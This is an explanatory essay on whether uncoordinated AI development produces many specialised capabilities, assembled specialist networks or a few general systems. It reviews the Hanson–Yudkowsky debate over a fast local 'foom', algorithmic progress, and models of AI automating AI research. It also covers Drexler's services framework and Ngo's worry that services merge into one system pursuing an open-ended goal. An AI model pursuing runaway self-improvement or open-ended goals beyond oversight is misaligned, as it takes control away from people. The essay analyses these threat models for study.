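# Whether uncoordinated AI development produces one integrated system or many separate capabilities

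## Three pictures of AI development and what each predicts

Many companies and research groups build artificial intelligence (AI) for their own customers or studies, and nobody plans the overall result. Researchers disagree about what that result is. It may be a collection of unrelated skills, a general capability that appears when specialised systems work together, or a set of general-purpose systems that a few developers build and everyone else repackages. The answer affects how governments would oversee AI. A government that expects a few general-purpose systems would inspect a few laboratories, while one that expects specialised systems to combine would have to monitor the exchanges between them.

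Suppose three firms that have never spoken to one another each sell an AI tool. One is a coding tool that writes and runs programs, one is a document reader that extracts figures from scanned reports, and one is a search agent that finds material on the web. A civil engineer wants to know which bridges in her region need repair first. The search agent could find the inspection reports, the document reader could extract the crack widths, and the coding tool could rank the bridges. Are there only three products here, or is there also a fourth ability, bridge assessment, that no firm set out to build?

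That depends on facts the story leaves out. If the document reader drops the units from the crack widths and nobody notices, the chain of tools produces a neat but worthless ranking. If all three products pass their work to the same underlying system, that system probably had the fourth ability from the start, and the engineer could have given it the whole job.

### Models, agents and products

Each product is built around a model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. To train a model, a developer feeds in examples, and an algorithm adjusts a vast set of internal numbers, called weights, when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. Pre-training on an immense stock of text, images or sound gives the model broad knowledge, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands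 of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images, to suit it to a particular use.

Adapting an existing model costs far less than building one from scratch. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report, while researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. So a market full of specialist models may consist largely of lightly adapted versions of a few expensive originals. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date.

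By itself, a language model answers one prompt and stops. A harness is the software around it that supplies tools (such as a web browser or a place to run code), a memory, and a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for practitioners, gives the common definition of an agent as a model plus a harness. An orchestrator is a program or agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. "Agent" has no widely accepted definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, so two counts of the agents on the market may cover different things.

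Hugging Face adds that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ. So a customer who compares the engineer's three tools learns little about how many models they use.

### Who builds, where capability sits, whether the parts combine

Arguments about AI development often treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether many organisations or few build the strongest systems; concentration is the degree to which a few hold the means of building them. The second is whether capability sits in one model or is spread over several. The third is about integration, which is whether separate skills or systems combine to do a task that none of them does alone.

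*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*, a May 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, makes an economic argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs many actors to provide capital and supply chains. AGI is roughly a system that can do any task people routinely do. The post's title can blur the difference between who takes part in building AGI and where the capability sits. The argument addresses only the first, since many banks, chip makers and customers can support a single model.

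Developers can also produce nearly the same system without coordinating, in the sense of deliberately agreeing on what to build. If five laboratories never confer, but each gathers much the same public web text, uses the same published design, and pays people to reward helpful answers, the result may be close to one general model in five copies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, offers these same similarities (overlapping data, similar training on human feedback, a shared basic architecture) as possible explanations for errors that the three models have in common, but does not separate their effects. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 language models on open-ended requests, where no single answer is right, and found that models from different developers often produced strikingly similar responses,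 sometimes with whole phrases in common.

Finished products converge as well. Google released a tool called Deep Research on 11 December 2024, OpenAI released one of the same name on 2 February 2025, and Perplexity followed on 14 February. Willison (2025) judged that all three do effectively the same thing, which is to collect information from many websites and turn it into a report within several minutes. The shared name suggests that the later firms were copying, which they could do without any agreement.

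In the opposite arrangement, one builder spreads capability over several models. ChatGPT, for example, combines models of different sizes behind one chat window, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many sellers can also rely on the same few models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. However, the index leaves out agents built for a single domain, such as coding-only or legal tools, which is where any independent specialists would be. The finding therefore applies to general-purpose agents and is little evidence about the engineer's document reader.

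The technical means of connecting the parts are now in place. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes two shared standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), that let agents from different vendors find one another, describe what they can do and exchange work. In its example, a hospital's agent queries an insurer's agent and a scheduling agent on the patient's phone, and together they arrange a medical appointment without a central platform in charge. But a protocol only carries the message, so it would still have delivered the crack widths without their units.

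### The three pictures

In the scatter picture, capabilities stay separate and do not combine. Each tool does its own job well, but what it learned helps little with other tasks, and chains of tools fail where one tool passes its output to the next. *Emergence is Overrated* comes closest to defending this view.

The paper, published in 2026, describes an archipelago of isolated islands of expertise, each brittle outside its own domain, with little transfer between them. Its author still counts the whole archipelago as general intelligence, arguing that human expertise is mostly like that too. This is partly a disagreement about what "general intelligence" means. Under either definition, it remains a question whether the archipelago gets the possible connections between domains ranked.

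In the assembly picture, general capability comes from connected specialists. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "patchwork AGI" for general capability that first appears in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. *Position* (2026) makes a related argument against relying on ever larger single models. It claims, based on theoretical derivations, that coordinated agents generalise better and need fewer examples.

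A small trial illustrates the assembly picture. *Economy of Minds* (2026) set up a simulated market in which agents bid for control of financial research tasks. One agent had all four available tools, and the others were specialists. The generalist did not drive out the specialists, which kept winning auctions. The paper attributes this to the generalist's instructions, which became broad and cautious because they had to cover every requirement within a limited prompt. This makes the result weaker evidence, since a model that needed fewer instructions might not have had the same handicap.

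In the few-generalists picture, a small number of developers build general systems, and most specialised products are the same models with different harnesses, instructions or fine-tuning. The cost of building a leading system supports this view. Recent history does too, since *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes AI's recent success to larger models, more data and more computing power. The paper also observes that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, with one generalist model prompted to act as, for example, both a document reader and a coding tool.

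The three pictures can all be partly true. A few general models might do most office work while separate, specialized systems remain in use in fields such as protein chemistry. Genewein and colleagues treat scaling single models and forming groups of agents as separate routes to more capable AI, which may advance at the same time and boost each other.

### Five observations that could tell them apart

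The table lists the predictions of each picture in its simplest form. The general factor in the top row is a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests.

| Observation | Scatter | Assembly | Few generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one general factor dominate test scores? | No; a score on one kind of test is a poor guide to the others | Weakly, among the single specialists | Yes; models that lead on one kind of test lead on most |
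| Does training on one task improve others? | Rarely, and it may do harm | Little within each specialist; breadth comes from connection | Often, even where the tasks look unrelated |
| How many independent sources of capability exist? | Many | Many, with different strengths and different errors | A handful, possibly with similar errors |
| Do mixed groups of agents beat the best single model at equal cost? | No; hand-overs fail or add nothing | Yes, above all on tasks that need several skills | Seldom; the best model already has the skills |
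| Can anyone forecast overall capability? | Skill by skill at best | Poorly; a better orchestrator could bring a jump | Fairly well, from the resources that go into training |

The row on mixed groups distinguishes assembly from the other two pictures, but not scatter from few generalists, because both predict, for opposite reasons, that groups won't win. The comparison must give the group and the single model equal computing power. Otherwise, a group of ten agents may beat one model only because it used ten times as much, and the single model might have done as well with ten attempts.

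Independent sources are harder to count than brand names, because models from different families can make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The comparison included only a few models, so it is a reason for caution when counting sources, not an estimate of how many there are.

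Forecasts also need care because an average over fifty unrelated skills can rise smoothly even if each skill improves in a few large steps, as long as the steps come at different times. The average then doesn't show lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in such steps. A steady overall trend is compatible with scatter, so forecasters have to check whether the individual skills rise together.

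The rows also overlap. If training on one task improves performance on most others, then better-trained models will lead on most tests, and little else is needed to produce a general factor. Treating the two as separate confirmations therefore counts much the same fact twice.

### Evidence that several pictures predict equally well

Many familiar observations have no place in the table, and an invented pair of probabilities shows why. Suppose the assembly picture gives an 80 per cent chance that firms now sell products in which an orchestrator directs several agents. Suppose the few-generalists picture also gives 80 per cent, since running several copies of one general model side by side saves time. Somebody then points to such a product. Bayes' rule states how far this should move opinion:

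odds after the observation = odds before it × (probability under assembly ÷ probability under few generalists)

Here the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so a person who began at even odds stays there, however impressive the product. Suppose instead that a careful trial finds that a mixed group beats the best single model at equal cost. If that result had a 60 per cent chance under the assembly picture and a 20 per cent chance under the few-generalists picture, the ratio is 3. Even odds then become three to one for assembly, or 75 per cent if these are the only two candidates. Because only the ratio matters, a result with a 5 per cent chance under both pictures would leave the odds unchanged, even though it would be very surprising.

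*Position* argues against relying on single models partly because no model leads on every benchmark. But a few general models of nearly equal strength would also rank differently from test to test, through chance and differences in what their developers emphasised. Uneven capability, often called jaggedness, has the same weakness as evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research from before December 2025, describes systems that excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Scatter predicts this, but general models with common blind spots would show the same pattern. Knowing whether models from different developers fail at the same tasks would be more informative.

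*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of its three models on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, where the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). A correlation of this size is weak evidence, by itself, that the models resemble one another, because their errors on each question contain the same outcome. Suppose that half the events happen, and that two forecasters choose their probabilities at random, independently of the question and each other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts a variance of 0.0625, so the errors correlate at 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. Forecasters with some skill would produce a different figure, but the shared outcome would still push it up.

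Agreement on a particular wrong answer is better evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard dataset, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from questions with one especially plausible wrong answer, which models with nothing else in common could both choose.

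## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and how its predictions fared

In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began arguing on their shared blog about how AI would become powerful. They met for a live debate in 2011 and kept writing about it until 2013, before the language models that now supply most of the evidence existed. Both expected machine intelligence to arrive, probably this century, and to speed up economic growth enormously. They disagreed about whether that growth would happen inside one system or across the whole economy.

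Yudkowsky expected a "foom", a fast and local rise in which one system leaves everything else behind within weeks or hours rather than decades. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thought size explained little of the difference in ability. He concluded that the programs of 2008 fell short of a human mind mostly because of their design. He guessed that about ten insights would close the gap, or possibly just one or two. A team with those insights wouldn't need much hardware, since on his rough estimate a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as clever as a person's. Such a system could improve its own design, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Rivals would gain nothing from this, because AI projects at the time used such different designs that one project could rarely use another's discoveries.

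Hanson expected a large community of builders and users to accumulate thousands of small insights and a great deal of knowledge about the world. As designs converged on common standards, teams would trade parts and results, and the whole field would advance together. His view is close to the assembly picture and resembles Eric Drexler's later view that general capability would arrive as a collection of AI services. Yudkowsky's forecast is the extreme case of the few-generalists picture, with one builder instead of a handful.

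### Hanson's argument from small innovations

Hanson argues from studies of innovation in general, which find that most of the value comes from many small improvements, with a big one now and then. If AI research is like that, each team gains a little at a time, and a rival a few steps behind can catch up. A team gets far ahead only if it finds one unusually large improvement that the others lack. A local takeover therefore requires AI progress to be much lumpier than progress in other fields, and Hanson sees no sign that it is.

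Hanson mainly uses citations to measure how unevenly a field advances. In a blog post, he pointed to research showing that citations follow the same distribution in most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He reasoned that if machine learning advanced in larger jumps than other fields, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations, and he expected that they did not. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he added the example of locomotives. The best locomotive at each date since about 1800 improved on earlier ones in steps, but the largest steps account for a small part of the total improvement.

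He applies the same reasoning to intelligence. He told AI Impacts that most of the value in any toolkit lies in the many specific tools and little in the most general ones, so a capable mind should consist mainly of tools that are not fully general. The argument depends on how many parts intelligence has. If it has ten, each discovery is large and the team that makes it may jump ahead, but no single discovery matters much if there are 100,000.

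The citation evidence is weaker than it looks. Hanson noted that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, in which case every field would show the same distribution however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely. But he also told AI Impacts that mathematics, where people think of a few core results as very powerful, has the same citation distribution as other fields. This uniformity may mean that citations don't measure the size of advances.

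A reader of Hanson's blog raised a different problem. The first nuclear bomb depended on many small advances that individually produced no explosion but together took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. Hanson's argument requires the effects of research to arrive in small steps, and small steps in the research don't guarantee that.

Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. In 2017 this DeepMind program learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, discarding centuries of accumulated strategy. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also recalled an analysis in which the earlier AlphaGo looked like a jump when plotted against time but was on trend when plotted against the computing power used.

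### The 2023 scoring

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor went through some 700 pages of the debate and scored the predictions for which evidence was available. The scoring was based on whether the 15 years after the debate would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | The reviewer's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will hand-coded knowledge lead to capable AI? | Almost certainly not | A promising approach | Yudkowsky |
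| Will AI arrive before computer copies of scanned brains? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can systems share what they have learned? | Only with great difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | Seldom | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress need vast computing power? | No, algorithms matter more | Largely | Hanson |
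| Does AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Much less than people think | Very much | Unclear |
| Will a few insights or a simple design be enough? | A few insights | Many small ones | Depends on the reading |

The row on hand-coded knowledge is about Cyc, a project whose staff enter facts about the world one by one as logical statements. Hanson expected serious AI efforts to import these facts. By 2011 he had conceded that Cyc might have too little knowledge or have it in the wrong format, and none of the leading systems needed to import them.

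Yudkowsky's worst prediction was about computing power. He had said that a desktop from 2008 would be enough. The reviewer dates modern deep learning from 2012, when the builders of AlexNet, an image classifier, wrote their code for graphics chips and could therefore train a much larger network than before. From then until 2020, the computing power used for training runs doubled about every six months, which Yudkowsky's claim would not have led a reader to expect.

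On sharing, the reviewer pointed out that almost everyone now uses the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement made for language also helps with speech or images. Developers also reuse one network's internal representations in another, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights.

The reviewer judged Hanson the overall winner by a small margin, but thought that different weights could produce anything from a tie to a clear win for him. Adding up the rows would be a poor way to decide the winner, since the two rows on sharing cover nearly the same question and computing power has mattered far more than Cyc.

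Several commenters disagreed with individual verdicts. One argued that the reviewer had been too kind to Hanson, who admired Cyc because he believed that intelligence needs separate engineering for each skill. If that were true, a general method that improves mainly with more computing power should not have worked. Others would have given Yudkowsky the row on shared learning. They said that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, and that averaging weights works only when the networks share a starting point and early training. Defenders of the original verdict replied that hobbyists were already transferring skills from GPT-4 to smaller models by training them on text GPT-4 had generated.

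A rival can catch up by reading about a method and training its own model with it, so the question of local growth hardly depends on whether two finished networks can exchange their contents. The relevant row is the one on sharing improvements, where the evidence for Hanson was strong.

Commenters also argued about computing power. One thought that modern research papers would help more than modern chips if either could be sent back to 2008. Another noted that a laptop can run a trained language model even though training one takes a data centre, which is roughly what one would expect if finding the algorithm is hard but thinking takes little computing power. Someone replied that the laptop models of the time were much weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning.

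Yudkowsky interprets the outcome in nearly the opposite way to the reviewer. He holds that reality turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was, because simple designs with more computing power produced systems that generalise across many tasks. The reviewer searched the text for the prediction Yudkowsky remembered making and could not find it. Yudkowsky did predict that human-level AI would be broad, but that prediction did not cover whether its design would be simple. He also softened his original forecast, concluding that if scaling alone can bring large gains, AI might spend some time at interesting levels below superintelligence before any foom begins.

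It seems fair to credit Hanson on computing power and Yudkowsky on breadth, though neither forecast the combination. General systems turned out not to need thousands of separately engineered skills, but the best ones cost so much to build that few organisations can do it. A small project in a basement, as Yudkowsky imagined, could not build one, and most of the many teams Hanson expected to contribute can only adapt what others have trained.

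### How large a step was the transformer?

The reviewer also leaned towards Hanson on whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described GPT-4 as the result of a hundred little improvements. That is one executive's impression, and Hanson had asked for better evidence. He told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if he saw large single innovations that made a big difference to performance, and he suggested looking for them by varying a system's architecture and the effort put into it, then comparing the effects. A 10 per cent gain from a better architecture would hardly affect his argument, but a gain of a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put one team far ahead of the rest.

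In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments close to the ones he described. They trained small language models without particular innovations and measured how much extra computation each needed to reach the same performance. They also compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a standard design for text before 2017, at a range of sizes.

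Most innovations saved less than a factor of two in computation. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but using all the innovations together saved only 7.9-fold. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with the amount of computation, to about 77-fold at 2017 levels and, by extrapolation, 352-fold at 2023 levels. Chinchilla scaling, a later correction to the balance between model size and training data, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, where successive multiplications add up, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, and the transformer alone makes up 72 per cent.

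The transformer is a large lump by Hanson's own standard, but it didn't put one team far ahead. Its advantage was modest in small models and grew only as developers bought more chips, so its value came in gradually over several years. Google researchers also published the design, so every developer with enough money could exploit it. Hanson's prediction that no team would take a runaway lead has held up so far, but his reason, that there would be no large innovations, looks doubtful. The sharing of ideas did more to prevent a runaway lead than the small size of each advance.

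These figures are uncertain. The largest transformers in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 is an extrapolation far beyond anything the researchers trained. Their reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, while an earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold. The missing factor of 6.5 could come from better data, which they did not test, or from many small innovations. Even if it all came from small innovations, the two large changes would still account for over 70 per cent of the total.

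The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline, so an annual figure means little unless the baseline is stated. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers, all of one improved type and each trained with more computation than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because the newer type has a constant twofold advantage over them.

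If this pattern continues, a small project working in a basement is less likely to pull ahead of large developers. An idea whose benefits appear only at large scale looks unimpressive in a small trial, so the developers with the most chips are better placed both to discover it and to use it. This makes AI development more concentrated even without secrecy or agreement among developers.

Hanson later gave architecture somewhat more weight. In *AI Architecture*, he observed that developers keep starting over with new architectures instead of building on old ones, and inferred that architecture had contributed substantially to progress, though probably less than hardware. He still judged language models to be within the usual range of variation. His preferred measure is the share of world income spent on AI systems. A commenter objected that this share could stay small even if AI did nearly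 all farming, mining and manufacturing, as long as it did them cheaply.

### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered algorithm

All this evidence comes from methods that people have already discovered. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the decisive method has yet to be discovered. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers scale or refine them. He says, for example, that they lack the ability to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

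People can do such things, so Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that a suitable algorithm exists. The brain's instructions have to fit into a fairly small genome. He attributes most of this ability to the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million similar units. The same brain design, without modification, let people develop farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", which would mean it has few parts rather than 100,000.

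From there he argues for a foom on different grounds from Yudkowsky's. He guesses that training a human-level system of this kind would require about one consumer graphics card. Once such a system did anything impressive, turning it into a superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. Self-improvement could speed this up, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

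Language models get their abilities largely by imitating human text. This quickly makes them useful but, he thinks, leaves them without a clear way to go beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, did with board games. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of effort, but going well past that level takes little more.

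Byrnes considers the objection that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it by now. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, and to mathematical proofs that look simple only afterwards. He also considers a subtler objection, which he associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If running faster or making many copies easily improves an AI, developers will do it early to make up for other weaknesses, and the system will pass through the human level gradually. Byrnes answers that a gradual rise requires some ingredient that is slow to add, and that he can't think what it would be.

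Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers needed years to work out how best to scale the transformer, and that finding the best way to scale another design might take similar effort. Byrnes offers a reply in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He questions the usual story of steady, exponential gains in efficiency, and to the extent that it is true, he attributes it to language models' dependence on data and computing power. He does not expect brain-like systems to share that dependence, but this is hard to check before anyone has built one.

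Hanson reads the evidence about brains differently. He told AI Impacts that an individual human who grew up without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. In his account, modest improvements in watching, copying and speaking let people accumulate discoveries over generations, and those discoveries account for the rest of the difference. If so, farming and rockets are evidence for the power of accumulated knowledge, and a newly built artificial brain would have a lot to learn. Some evidence does support Byrnes, since deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language invented one. But inventing a grammar is a long way from inventing a rocket, and the brain's existence doesn't establish the 30 person-years or the single graphics card.

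If training is that cheap, locality is harder to defend, because Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such a system once the method is known. The first group would stay ahead only if its system became overwhelmingly powerful before the others caught up, so the argument depends heavily on the short timetable. Steady progress in language models isn't evidence against his view, because he expects it too, but a language model that built a large company on its own would be.

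### AI systems that do AI research

Yudkowsky's original story relied on AI improving AI, which developers can now partly measure. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration.

Those two findings can both be true. Suppose that research tasks are done one after another and that AI makes 26 per cent of the work instantaneous. The other 74 per cent takes as long as before, so the whole runs 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Real research isn't a simple sequence, and Claude's share of the work still takes time, but the calculation shows why AI can do a large share of the work without making research much faster.

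Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even when developers added no researchers and no chips. In their model, more capable AI adds to research effort, the extra effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms make the next AI more capable. The acceleration sustains itself if

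return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. If the product is below 1, the growth rate falls over time, because new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Fully automating research wouldn't by itself change that.

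Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, since research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Past models suggest that the last term is about 6.5. The middle term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

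Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been at most about 9 per cent a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have more recently reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out at 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

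In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call this calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Simple arithmetic supports their caution. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when the whole of training is counted. Using that figure instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to between 7 and 8 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. If the engineers' fourfold gain is then replaced with twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent, back below the threshold. Whether the estimate exceeds the threshold therefore depends on which survey and which growth rate one believes. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each extra point to be rising, since the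 step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half until somebody improved the other. *Lossy self-improvement* argues more broadly that friction will limit acceleration. It accepts that models will become central to their own development, but predicts that adding more agents and chips will bring more loss and repetition, so that progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

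If new algorithms help only when run with more computing power, as the transformer did, a laboratory full of brilliant AI researchers would still have to wait for chips. But developers may have found such algorithms because they were buying more chips every year and looked for ideas that suited a growing supply. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore treats the pattern as possible support for arguments either for or against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

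The breadth of any acceleration matters as much for the three pictures as its speed. The feedback runs only through skills that help improve AI, and these are strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and parts of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think a rapid rise in these narrow skills is more likely in the near term than a rapid rise in all skills. The resulting system would be far ahead in some fields and slow to improve in others, until it discovered something in the narrow fields that also helped in the rest, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. Yudkowsky assumed that an AI good enough to redesign itself would be good at everything else too.

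Fast growth does not have to be local, either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between research sectors and the extra income that funds more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to explosive growth within six years. Other industries and the income they generate drive part of this growth, which makes it much closer to Hanson's economy-wide rise than to one system in a basement.

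Speed could still turn a small lead into a large one. If the pace of progress triples, a three-month lead is worth as much as a nine-month lead was before. So far, the signs of feedback come from more than one company. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, while Anthropic was reporting its own gains. A local foom would require one of them to get so far ahead that the other could no longer overtake it, and a rise in AI-led research at both doesn't show that happening.

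## Arguments and models for capability assembled from specialists

### Services that build services

AI can speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) based a model of advanced AI called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) on this possibility. A service is a system that performs a bounded task for someone, such as translating a text or planning a car's route. Drexler expected services to multiply until together they covered nearly everything people do, without anyone building a single system that could do it all.

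Drexler (2019) argues in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* that AI systems will in time automate AI research and development, because it consists of tasks, such as developing systems, testing them, monitoring them in use and upgrading them. Better development tools then help to produce even better ones, so the technology as a whole improves faster even though no individual tool modifies itself. The eventual result is a service that develops other services on request. Drexler considers this to be general intelligence, and wrote that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", plays the role of the "G" in AGI, for "general".

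This arrangement is general because it can build the tools it lacks as well as connect existing ones. The engineer who wants to rank her bridges could ask a development service for a bridge-assessment tool instead of chaining a search agent to a document reader. The service would gather records of inspected bridges, train a model on them, test it and deliver it to her.

Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. A person may seem intelligent because she learns quickly or because she already knows a lot, and in people the two usually go together. In software, one system can learn a skill and pass it to another system that never changes. Drexler therefore thinks that a self-modifying agent would offer developers little, and that superintelligent services would already exist by the time such an agent became easy to build.

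A system built for a bounded task can still have broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which benefits from extensive knowledge of the world, and developers were already training translation systems on open-ended collections of text. This makes his model hard to test against its rivals, because a general language model in a harness that restricts it to translation counts as a service in his sense, but the few-generalists picture predicts the same product.

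Drexler presents the model mainly as a prediction that developers will go on building bounded services. He also partly recommends that they do, because people can compare competing services and use one to criticise another. Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, adds that a system of services need not behave like one agent with a goal, even if each service has one. For instance, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may aim for different prices and settle on a third. These are reasons to prefer services, but not evidence that the market will supply them.

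### Whether the services would merge

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, was broadly sympathetic in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) to the claim that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. For example, a service might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as people do. But Ngo doubted that the services would stay separate. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified one.

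He used his own post as an example of a task that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that wrote essays. He objected to modules whose roles people specify in advance, though not to internal modules in general, because systems that learned their own internal structure had been beating systems structured by hand.

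Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a legal service and a medical service both need to read carefully, remember and reason, building those faculties once takes less work than building them twice. If the shared system can also learn new tasks as quickly as a person does, nobody needs to train a new service for each task, and it is hard to say how the shared system differs from AGI.

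Something must also decide which services to use for an unfamiliar job. Ngo thought this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long-term plans, which makes it look much like the single agent Drexler hoped to do without. Commercial pressure also pushes towards a single system. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice has no reason to stay involved in decisions, and the company may end up with one consolidated system pursuing an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this outcome would be dangerous.

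The point about shared faculties has held up well. Developers now use one language model for translation, programming and summarising. Division of tasks is harder to judge. Agents routinely split up research and programming jobs, but when the same model does every part, both sides of each hand-over have the same background knowledge, so Ngo's difficulty hardly arises. The overseer is a problem specifically for the assembly view. If the overseer has to be the most general model in the group, then that one model already has most of the group's generality.

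### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation

Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, saw an old economic question in this dispute. He noted that his own argument against a sudden local takeover was about lumpy innovation, while Drexler's was about lumpy tasks. Tasks are lumpy if one system has to do many of them together because splitting them up would be much less efficient.

Innovation can be lumpy without tasks being lumpy, and vice versa. A single large invention can spread through thousands of narrow products, while many small advances can all go into one increasingly broad system because the tasks belong together. Evidence about the size of inventions such as the transformer is therefore not enough to determine whether capability will sit in one system or many.

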